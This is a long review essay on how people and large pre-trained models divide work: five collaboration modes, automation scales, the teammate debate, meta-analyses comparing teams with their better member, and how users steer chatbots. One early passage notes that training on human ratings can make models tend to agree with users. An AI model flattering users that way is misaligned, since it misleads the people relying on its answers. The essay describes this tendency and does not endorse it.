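# How people and large pre-trained models work together: the modes of collaboration and the risks of each

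## Five ways of dividing the work between a person and a model

Human–AI collaboration is work that a person and an AI system do together. For example, a radiologist might read a scan alongside a program's opinion, or a help desk might let software answer the easy questions and leave the hard ones to its staff. Research on such collaboration predates current technology. In the 1970s, engineers asked how much control of an undersea vehicle an operator should leave to the computer, and psychologists, computer scientists and organisational researchers have since studied versions of that question.

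In most of the newer cases, the AI system is a large pre-trained model (also called a foundation model), which developers train on broad data, such as text from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. Language models, the most familiar kind, build their output one fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the user's request and the text so far. *From Prompts to Context* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) links several well-known weaknesses to this process. The output follows statistical regularities in the training data, so it can be fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination, and it can repeat the biases of that data. After pre-training, developers adjust the model using human ratings, which can make it tend to agree with the user.

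Earlier decision aids did one job. A hospital warning system for sepsis takes a fixed set of measurements and returns an alert. Its designers decided when they built it that the software would raise the alarm and the clinician would act, and they could measure how often the system was wrong. A pre-trained model can summarise the patient's record, propose a diagnosis, write to the family doctor and then criticise its own letter. The user, rather than the designer, decides how to divide this work through what they type, often without noticing.

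Ordinary language lets people work this way without special training. However, *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversation can hide the state of the system and weaken the user's precision and control, whereas an old-fashioned form shows its settings and offers an undo button. A chat window also looks the same whether the model is good or bad at the task.

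A mode here is a recurring way of dividing initiative, execution, decision and checking between a person and a model. Modes differ in who starts the next step, who carries it out, who decides whether the result stands, and who checks it. Deciding is often separate from checking. A doctor who signs a letter has decided that it stands, but has checked it only if they compared it with the record.

### One letter, five modes

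Vats and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sort the ways people work with a finished model into five modes. They treat separately the work people do on a model before its release, such as labelling data and ranking outputs. A single task, such as writing a hospital discharge letter, can pass through all five modes. For example, when a patient with heart failure goes home after a week on the ward, the family doctor needs a page that gives the diagnosis, the treatment, the changes to the medicines and the next steps.

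When *the person steers*, the hospital doctor types an instruction, reads the draft and types the next one, such as to make it shorter, leave out the X-ray or add that the diuretic dose went up on Tuesday. The doctor starts every step, decides and checks, and the model carries out each step. The risk is that the letter's quality depends on the doctor's instructions, so anything the doctor forgets to ask for will be missing.

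When *the model advises*, the doctor writes and the model comments. It might flag that a dose in the letter differs from the drug chart, or suggest a blood test in a week. It may comment on request or unprompted, but the doctor decides what to do with the comments. The risk is over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias when the person defers without checking. The opposite error is under-reliance, or rejecting the model when it is right. Both errors are easier to avoid if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the suggestions it marks as 90 per cent certain should be correct.

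When *both contribute*, either party can start a step and either can carry it out. For example, the model drafts the account of the admission, the doctor reorganises it, the model returns a note that the follow-up plan no longer fits the diagnosis, and the doctor rewrites the plan and asks for two versions of the last paragraph. The decision is still formally the doctor's, but checking the text is awkward because the doctor wrote part of it. The risk is that after six rounds nobody can say where the sentence about the diuretic came from or whose job it was to verify it.

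*Control is handed over* when the model writes and sends the letters for uncomplicated admissions alone and passes the rest to a doctor. A handoff is the transfer of a case, or of control, from model to person or back. Whoever holds the case starts the steps, carries them out and decides, so almost everything depends on the rule for when to transfer it. The risk is that a handoff comes too late, happens too often, or goes to a doctor who has never met the patient.

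Finally, *the person supervises agents*. An agent is a model that plans and takes many steps with tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The doctor sets a goal, such as finishing the paperwork for the twelve patients who leave tomorrow. The agent opens the records, drafts the letters, sends prescriptions to the pharmacy and books appointments. The doctor may review its plan beforehand and answer approval prompts, requests to allow one action before the agent takes it. Afterwards the doctor can inspect the execution trace, the record of the agent's steps. The agent starts and carries out nearly everything, and the doctor checks the process as well as the product. The risk is that the agent misreads a medicine list early on and the mistake spreads to the letter, the prescription and the appointment before anyone checks.

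In general terms, Vats and colleagues describe the modes like this:

| Mode | Person's role | Model's role | Characteristic risk | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person steers | Instructs, corrects, states preferences | Adjusts its output to that input | Biased, inconsistent or too narrow feedback | Varied sources of feedback, trained evaluators, clear rubrics, adversarial checks |
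| The model advises | Makes the final decision | Suggests, summarises, explains, retrieves | Too much trust; missed signs of uncertainty | Visible confidence, explanations, a way to override |
| Both contribute | Designs, reviews and revises alongside the model | Proposes, critiques, revises, redirects | Unclear roles, authorship or next steps | Clear turn-taking, revision history, confirmation steps |
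| Control is handed over | Steps in as expert, driver or analyst | Sorts cases, flags uncertainty, transfers control | Handoffs too late, too frequent, or to an unprepared person | Escalation rules, monitoring of the person's readiness, shared awareness of the situation |
| The person supervises agents | Sets goals, reviews plans, intervenes | Plans, uses tools, carries out long tasks | Errors that build up silently; opaque tool use and responsibility | Plan review, approval checkpoints, execution traces, a way to interrupt, audit logs |

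The safeguards are proposals, and the table gives no measured effect for any of them. Several also depend on solving another problem. Displaying a model's confidence, for example, helps only if that confidence is calibrated. There is also a risk that isn't specific to any one row. As models take on more of the work, people can end up only checking it, and Vats and colleagues warn that they may then lose skill and interest. Losing the ability to do a task unaided through reliance on a system is called deskilling. A junior doctor who has only ever approved discharge letters may not be able to write one.

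### What other classifications catch

The oldest alternative to the five modes is a scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance. Their scale has ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer at level five acts if the person approves. At level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. One hospital might hold the letter until a doctor signs it, while another sends it at six o'clock unless a doctor stops it. The five modes do not distinguish between these arrangements, although the difference matters on a busy evening when the doctor does nothing, because the second hospital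 still sends the letter.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the ladder into four, one for each function a system can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different level. A hospital might completely automate collecting test results, leave the choice of medicines to the doctor, and automate sending the letter. A single mode label for the whole letter would hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what the person does and can create new coordination work, so one cannot work out the person's job by subtracting the machine's. This applies to every classification here.

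The ladder assumes that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this assumption and treats the two as separate dimensions. A surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control of the incision. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX: the manual did not describe the flight-control software, and the airline's pilots were not trained to override it. The distinction matters particularly for the supervision of agents, where human control can vary within the same mode. A doctor who can read the plan, stop the agent and undo its actions has a lot of control over a highly automated process, while one who clicks "allow" forty times has very little. It is less clear how often designers can combine high automation with high human control. Shneiderman conceded in 2020 that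 doing so for poorly understood tasks in changing conditions was still a matter for research.

The Human Agency Scale measures how much human involvement a task needs, whereas the ladder measures how much the machine does. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, define five levels. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and together outperform either alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. In early 2025 the researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration their tasks would require, and had 52 AI experts rate what was feasible. In 45.2 per cent of the occupations, H3 was the level workers most often wanted.

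The scale adds a way to judge whether the task calls for an arrangement and whether the worker wants it, which the five modes don't cover. But its definition of H3 assumes synergy, meaning that the person and model together do better than whichever of the two does better alone. Synergy has to be measured, since two parties can share a job equally and still do worse than one of them would have done alone. It is also much harder to get than augmentation in the narrow sense, which is the gain of person plus model over the person alone. (Shao and colleagues use "augmentation" more loosely, for all tasks at H3 and above.) The experts' ratings also deserve some caution. Agreement among them on the feasible level was moderate, at 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they were judging the agents of early 2025.

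Lê and colleagues divide generative AI into tool, partner and autonomous agent, using three useful criteria: how fully the person specifies the task, how much initiative the AI takes, and how far it shapes intermediate decisions. The last criterion covers influence that the question "who decides?" tends to miss. Suppose the doctor asks for three possible follow-up plans and picks one. The doctor made the final decision, but the model made an earlier one when it produced those three plans and not others. By these criteria the model is a partner, even if the staff call it a tool.

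Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, works with two dimensions. Autonomy is the scope of what the AI may do independently, and initiative is whether it waits for the person or begins by itself. They yield four patterns:

| | AI waits for the person | AI begins by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | Instruction: the person probes with prompts and reflects on the replies | Assistance: the AI does a supporting part of the job |
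| **Wide scope** | Delegation: the AI completes a self-contained task | Co-creation: the AI contributes as a peer |

The five modes in the scheme of Vats and colleagues group together different kinds of assistance. A model that answers questions and one that interrupts both count as advisers, yet they make very different demands on a person's attention. In Weiss's example, agents inside a text editor comment on the claims in whatever the writer has just changed.

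Weiss also identifies a tension in each pattern that a designer can manage but not remove. Delegation frees the person for other work but detaches them from the output, so Weiss advises checking a selection of the results and taking back control when they disappoint. Co-creation brings in another perspective but dilutes the person's ownership. Instruction makes tacit knowledge explicit, but the more structure the person gives a prompt, the less likely they are to notice what the structure left out. A person typically begins with Instruction, learns what the task consists of, and only then moves to one of the other patterns. All this assumes a domain expert who can judge the output, and Weiss states that the patterns do not directly apply to novices or learners. Several of the safeguards in the table of five modes make the same assumption without stating it. For example, an override button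 is of little use unless the person can tell when to press it.

### Whether a model can be a teammate

Calling a computer system a partner, collaborator or teammate has consequences, and researchers have long argued about these terms. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of collaboration frameworks, traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague with which a person cooperates, while Douglas Engelbart imagined a system that a person works inside and controls.

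The case for "teammate" usually starts from organisational psychology, which defines a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argues that AI agents can fit this definition because they can take on assigned tasks within a shared objective and contribute to coordination as well as to the task. A committee of the US National Academies, writing with military operations in mind, argues similarly in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. It reasons that a soldier's helmet and map are not team members because they are not interdependent with the soldier. A search dog can be one, and armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human. It also need not equal the others in ability or authority. The committee thinks the metaphor directs designers to the right problems, since the need for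 coordination grows as a machine becomes more capable. It conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of an effective teammate. That judgement predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about present models, and the argument that a teammate is defined by its function does not depend on it.

Shneiderman rejects this outright: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." The committee quotes a later version of the objection, in which Shneiderman asks whether designers can build systems that live up to the image or whether users "will be misled, deceived, and disappointed", and proposes "supertool" as a better word. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports other critics' complaint that the language of collaboration hides the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people. The same paper adds that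 calling an AI a teammate does not show that the pair performs well, which is clearly true, though enthusiasts often forget it.

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology firms. When they thought of a language model as a tool, they knew who was responsible for its errors, and their organisations were usually comfortable with it. When they thought of it as a teammate, responsibility was less clear, and some delayed or dropped systems that worked well technically. They still liked the teammate framing for brainstorming, where nothing is final. Many deliberately switched between the two framings by narrowing the task or adding a review step. One engineer said the breakthrough was making the role clearer rather than making the model better. The interviews do not show that either framing leads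 to fewer errors.

Part of the trouble is that "team" covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) identifies five quite different kinds of team in 53 experimental papers. In one study of human–AI teams, a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI fly photographic reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one kind of team carry over to another. They also set out four types of interdependence that help with the dispute. Members may contribute separately to a common result, act in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work together as a unit. When a model finishes a discharge letter and a doctor then approves it, they act in sequence, while joint drafting goes back and forth. Whether a person and a pre-trained model are interdependent therefore depends on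 the mode of collaboration.

Vats, Nizam and colleagues called the 2024 version of their paper *A Survey on Human-AI Teaming with Large Pre-Trained Models*, but the journal version of August 2026 has "collaboration" in its title. It defines collaboration as a partnership in which people and AI systems coordinate complementary strengths and pursue a shared goal "without the tight interdependence and joint accountability". However, the new text still uses "human-AI teams" freely and has a section on shared accountability. Excluding tight interdependence also fits badly with the mode in which control is handed over, because a driver who must take the wheel when the car gives up control depends heavily on the car's timing.

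The case for excluding joint accountability is stronger, because hardly anyone in the dispute opposes it. Even the National Academies committee, which is attached to the team metaphor, holds that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and should be in charge of the team. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* treats accountability as a difference between teams with AI and teams of people. Both camps could therefore accept a fairly modest use of "team" to mean the person and the model taken together when judging the quality of their joint result. This use doesn't imply that the model can be held accountable for anything.

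### How firm the five modes are

The review uses the five modes to organize the literature and does not present them as a discovery. The review team searched Google Scholar for work from 2014 to 2025, divided the results among its members, filtered them to fit the structure they wanted, and added selected papers on agents up to early 2026. They describe the review as "not systematic", so it cannot show that there are exactly five modes or how common each one is. The 2024 version did not contain the scheme, and the journal version still calls the supervision of agents "emerging".

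The categories also overlap. Vats and colleagues cite the same work on software that allocates control between driver and car as an example of a model augmenting a person and as an example of control handoff. They list work on chains of prompts under both steering and augmentation. This overlap is a weakness for counting cases, but it matters less for identifying what is likely to go wrong with a given arrangement.

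The type of task doesn't determine the mode either. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied almost 250,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that people's share of control ranged across the whole Human Agency Scale within nearly every category of task. The mode can also change within one sitting. A doctor asks the model whether a drug interaction is worth mentioning (advice), likes the answer and asks for a paragraph on it (steering), trades versions of the paragraph with the model (joint work), and at the end of a long shift tells an agent to finish the remaining letters and send them. No one announces these changes, so when the last letter goes out, the doctor may still be checking only as carefully as the first question required.

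## Measuring whether the team beats its members

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 per cent of a set of diagnoses right, a model working alone gets 80 per cent, and the doctor using the model gets 78 per cent. The model has improved the doctor's accuracy by 8 points, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do 2 points better with the model alone. Much of the disagreement about how well people and AI work together comes from experiments that report only one of these comparisons.

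The two comparisons correspond to augmentation and synergy, the gains introduced earlier. If T is the team's score, and H and A are the scores of the person alone and the AI alone, then:

- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the higher of the two solo scores

In the example, augmentation is +8 points and synergy is −2. Many researchers call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by errors instead of scores, so the team's error must be smaller than both the person's and the model's. The paper also points out that the team may reach an answer neither member would have given alone.

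When the model is the better member, synergy is the share of cases in which the team corrects the model's error minus the share in which it changes the model's right answer to a wrong one. In every 100 cases, the doctor might have corrected 6 of the model's 20 errors and changed 8 of its 80 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Synergy can therefore be negative even when the doctor catches some of the model's errors.

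The right measure depends on the choice someone faces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, note that measuring augmentation is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since a person will do the job anyway. Otherwise an organisation could use the better member alone. They describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69, so augmentation was higher (+14) but synergy was negative (−4).

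### What the average experiment finds

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or essay grades. To combine the results, researchers often use Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better on average by half a standard deviation.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The team outperformed its better member when that was the person (g = 0.46), but did worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the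 AI.

Most of those experiments used classifiers and other older AI, and in over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. There was reason to hope that generative AI would do better, especially since the few tasks that involved creating something had shown an average gain, though it was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with a meta-analysis that updates itself. They fixed the eligibility rules, search strategy and main analyses in advance. AI agents search for papers, screen the abstracts, read the full texts and extract the numbers, repeating the process on a schedule. A paper qualifies if it is in English, is peer-reviewed and reports an original experiment with scores for people working alone and for people working with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 the agents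 had narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

The pattern was the same as before. People with AI outperformed people alone, at g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than the better member, at g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This confidence interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the results don't show that synergy has deteriorated since then.

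*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4, 74 per cent for physicians without it and 92 per cent for the model alone. Augmentation was 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and synergy was −16 points. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams essentially never achieved full complementarity.

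*AutoAnalysis* also looked for conditions associated with better results. As one would expect, people gained more from the AI when it was the stronger member of the team. Dividing the labour, for example by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks, was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations from the AI were associated with more augmentation, but the paper reports no such link with synergy. These are correlations from separate analyses, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways.

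Other reasons for caution about the synergy figure are more serious. It rests on only 54 experiments, while the augmentation figure rests on 451. Removing eight outlying experiments moved the synergy figure closer to zero, to −0.20, though it was still clearly negative. The results also varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so a manager can't use the average to predict the effect in a particular office. For augmentation, effects were larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

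The automation adds some uncertainty. In samples of 30 papers per stage, a second agent from a different model family agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made after full reading. It found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also did their own checks, which they describe as small. I would worry more about the delay from peer review, because it means many of the experiments will have tested models well behind those of late 2026.

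### Ability alone and ability with a model

An average over experiments does little to explain why one person gains from a model and another doesn't. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate how good people are at a task from how good they are at doing it with AI. They reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are from 2024, so the results are already somewhat dated.

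The method comes from educational testing. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

- alone: probability correct = logistic(θ − β)
- with the model: probability correct = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with the model. β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when a model is available. The logistic function turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Because different people answer the same questions, the researchers can estimate ability separately from the luck of getting easy questions.

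A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone (θ) and with AI (κ) predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between θ and κ was only 0.34, so people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. Three questions are too few to measure a person's solo ability well, and the correlation was higher, at 0.64, among people who had answered six alone. Even then, solo ability left much of collaborative ability unexplained. Weaker performers gained most from the chatbot, and the variance in ability fell by 59 per cent, partly because strong performers had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions.

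Riedl and Weidmann also used a language model to rate people's prompts for signs that they were thinking about what the chatbot knew or needed to know, such as explaining what they had already tried or questioning a doubtful step. People whose prompts showed more of these signs did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well people did alone. This is suggestive, but people who write good prompts may differ in other ways, and the researchers say they can't establish cause.

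Overall, people improved by 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. They improved even on questions that the model "could not solve alone", though less than on the others. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people weren't simply copying the AI's answers.

They contrast this with one-way advice, using data that Bansal and colleagues released in 2021. In that experiment, 1,621 people judged the tone of book and beer reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Those who had AI help saw a fixed answer, a confidence level and an explanation, and couldn't reply. They beat unaided people by 6 to 25 points where the AI was right, but did 11 to 14 points worse where it was wrong. They did worse than unaided people on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong.

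Riedl and Weidmann compared these teams with an ideal team that uses the AI's answer whenever that answer is right and the person's answer otherwise. The real teams achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the ideal team's gain over its better member. The section on advice covers how often people follow AI and why.

### Why a positive result and a negative average can both hold

The two findings mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The gains of 16 and 24 points are over the person alone, which makes them augmentation by the definition above. *AutoAnalysis* also finds substantial augmentation. Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" more broadly, for improvement from the joint process, including the skill of deciding whose answer to keep.

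They also report that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which scored 71 per cent. But this comparison depends heavily on the test format. In *ChatBench*, the source of the original data, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested GPT-4o in two ways. In one, it could reply only with the letter of its chosen option, and it scored the 71 per cent in this format. In the other, it could write freely, as in an ordinary chat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the last column covering people who went straight to the chatbot.

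| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone, letter only | GPT-4o alone, writing freely | Person with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |

The pairs scored about 78 per cent, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. Synergy is about +7 points against the letter-only model and about −9 points against the model writing freely, which scored about 87 per cent. Both figures come from the same people and the same conversations.

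The free-writing test seems fairer to me, since anyone who replaced the pair with a model would let it work through the problem. It may be a little too strict on the pair, though, because the model alone received each question word for word, while participants could not copy and paste. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o alone always got right. The chatbot had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of them. People had often left out something important or asked a slightly different question. An office worker who can paste in the whole document would avoid some of these mistakes.

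The same problem affects the gains on questions the model "could not solve alone". Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the model got it right no more than half the time in the letter-only format. GPT-4o could solve many of these questions when it wrote out its reasoning, as it did in the conversations. This makes the contrast with one-way advice less clear, because the AI in the 2021 experiment showed people a wrong answer, whereas the chatbot may have shown them a right one.

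However, another of their analyses does measure the model by its free-writing accuracy, on the hardest cases, where the person and the model would each probably have been wrong alone. In these cases, pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 8.1. I take this as modest evidence that conversation can produce answers neither partner would have reached alone, at least with these models and on questions that leave plenty of room for improvement.

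The strength of the model matters too. When the models worked alone and wrote freely, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. The gap shrank to 9 points once people were asking the questions, because working with a person lowered GPT-4o's results and slightly raised Llama's. Pairs using Llama scored about 69 per cent, against 64 for Llama writing freely and 61 for people alone, which is positive synergy. Much of this reflects the mix of subjects, since people were far better than Llama at the moral questions but worse at the mathematics. Giving the moral questions to people and everything else to Llama would have scored about 70 per cent without any conversation.

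Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure whether a team beats its members, but they are unlike most office work. A person can recognise a right answer among four options without being able to produce it, and the maximum score is fixed. The results may not carry over to writing a report or planning a project, where a person can contribute in more ways and also do more damage.

A smaller worry is that everyone worked alone before working with the chatbot, so practice could have inflated the gain. But some participants answered a second set of questions alone before they got help, and did slightly worse on it, probably from fatigue. If anything, the order made AI help look a little less useful than it was.

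Finally, many individual results could be positive even though the average is −0.35. An experiment with well-matched partners and a real exchange of information could show synergy even if most experiments don't.

### Whether people get the chance to learn

To use an adviser well, a person has to learn when it is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments rarely allow this. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis received outcome feedback, meaning that they found out the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers had been right.

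Synergy averaged 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Conditions with AI explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

This is a plausible reason why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 analysis. An explanation draws attention to features of a case, such as a shadow on a scan. If people then learn whether the AI was right, they can work out which explanations to trust, but without that feedback, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

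The evidence for this is thin, however. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if these confirm the effect, many workplaces will find the result hard to use. A doctor may learn months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes learning difficult.

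### What the person has to add as models improve

A team can gain from a weaker member only if that member is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. If the doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases and the model in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would reach 94 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 15 cases and the limit falls to 85 per cent. If the doctor also misses every case that the model misses, the limit is 80 per cent, which the model reaches alone.

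In practice there is no perfect judge. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine two answers using each member's confidence. In its mathematical model, no such rule can beat the better member once the two members' errors are too strongly correlated, because they then disagree mostly when both are unsure. The paper's simple formula for the cut-off is exact only when accuracy is near chance, so it isn't much use for deciding what a particular hospital should do. The result also doesn't cover conversations that produce new answers.

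In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider people who can't be sure how good the AI's information is. If the person tends to be right where the AI is wrong, so that their errors are negatively correlated, some strategies guarantee an improvement despite this uncertainty.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could improve on the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They recruited over 420 people online to answer questions on general knowledge, long documents, science and detecting deception. The model alone scored 68.9 per cent, and the people's majority answer scored 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so always choosing the better answer would have scored about 78 per cent. Choosing by confidence scored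 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

The team lost most of the available gain because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The rule for allocating cases, which a later section covers, therefore matters as much as the person's knowledge. Specialists might have added more than these participants, but they too would need to know which of the model's answers to question.

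*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the same problem formally. In its model, synergy is possible only when the AI is good enough to help the person but not so good that replacing the person is the better choice. This window narrows as the person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's.

When a model is very accurate, having a person check its answers helps only if that person rarely overrules correct ones. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, a person who catches every mistake adds 2 points. But if the same person also overrules 3 per cent of the model's correct answers, the team loses almost 3 points and does worse than the model alone.

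So for synergy to survive, the person needs information that the model lacks, or a way of checking its work that catches errors the model misses. General competence at the same task isn't enough. For example, a doctor may know from talking to a patient that he can't open his pill bottles. If nobody has written this in the record, even an excellent model will miss it when it drafts the discharge letter. Once someone adds it, the model can use it too, and the doctor's advantage can disappear.

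These scores hardly capture people's contribution in specifying the task. Margondai and colleagues argue that people's work will shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. Verification can show up in T, but researchers usually specify the task themselves, by choosing the question and defining the right answer before they test the model "alone". Hospital doctors, for example, may be indispensable for deciding what the family doctor needs to know, and still make the letters worse when they edit the model's drafts.

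## The person steers and the model responds

Someone who steers a model has to specify the task, and they mostly do it in pieces, through repeated instructions, drafts and corrections.

The hospital doctor wants the discharge letter to enable the family doctor to take over the patient's care on Monday, but only types "write a discharge letter from these notes". The model guesses the rest, such as how long the letter should be and which of forty test results matter, and its guesses tend towards what is typical of such letters. The doctor compares the model's draft with the goal, notices that the higher diuretic dose is missing and types a correction. The model then writes a new version from the whole conversation so far, including its own first draft.

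*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) connects the difficulty of instructing a model to an older design concept, Donald Norman's "gulf of execution". This is the gap between wanting something and working out which actions will bring it about. A chat window accepts any sentence, so it gives the doctor few clues about what the instructions leave out. The model's guesses are also hard to spot in the draft, because they look the same as details the doctor supplied.

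People also steer models before release by rating their answers. In the standard method, according to Vats and colleagues, a model generates several answers to a request and human raters choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Simpler variants use the raters' choices to adjust the first model directly.

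Biased, inconsistent or overly narrow feedback can do damage both in a conversation and in training. A doctor who only asks for shorter drafts may end up with a letter that has no follow-up plan. If raters reward brevity in the same way, the model may omit the plan at every hospital that uses it. Ziems and colleagues point out that raters' social positions shape what a model learns to value, and that clients and project managers often decide which values count. The doctor can correct their own request in the next message, but will rarely know when raters' feedback has shaped the model's default behavior.

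### How people steer in practice

The study of Claude conversations by Shao and colleagues shows how people ordinarily steer a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled 249,834 conversations from its consumer chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never read them. They wrote questions about each conversation, such as how precise the requests were and who was in charge. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, used a language model to answer the questions and returned totals for groups of similar conversations.

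Most people made vague requests. Requests averaged 2.74 on a six-point scale of precision, and the most common score was 2, which means a general direction without much precision. In 41 per cent of conversations, people asked for the entire output at once. Even so, the person led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18 per cent. The setting makes human-led work more likely, since a chatbot does nothing until someone types, and the sample left out Anthropic's agent products.

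People put in more effort when more was at stake. Among tasks with identifiable stakes, the classifier rated 44 per cent as consequential, such as a delicate email to a client, and 12 per cent as high-stakes, such as a regulatory filing. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones, and the requests were about a fifth more precise. People used the output unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations about trivial tasks and 13 per cent of those about high-stakes ones.

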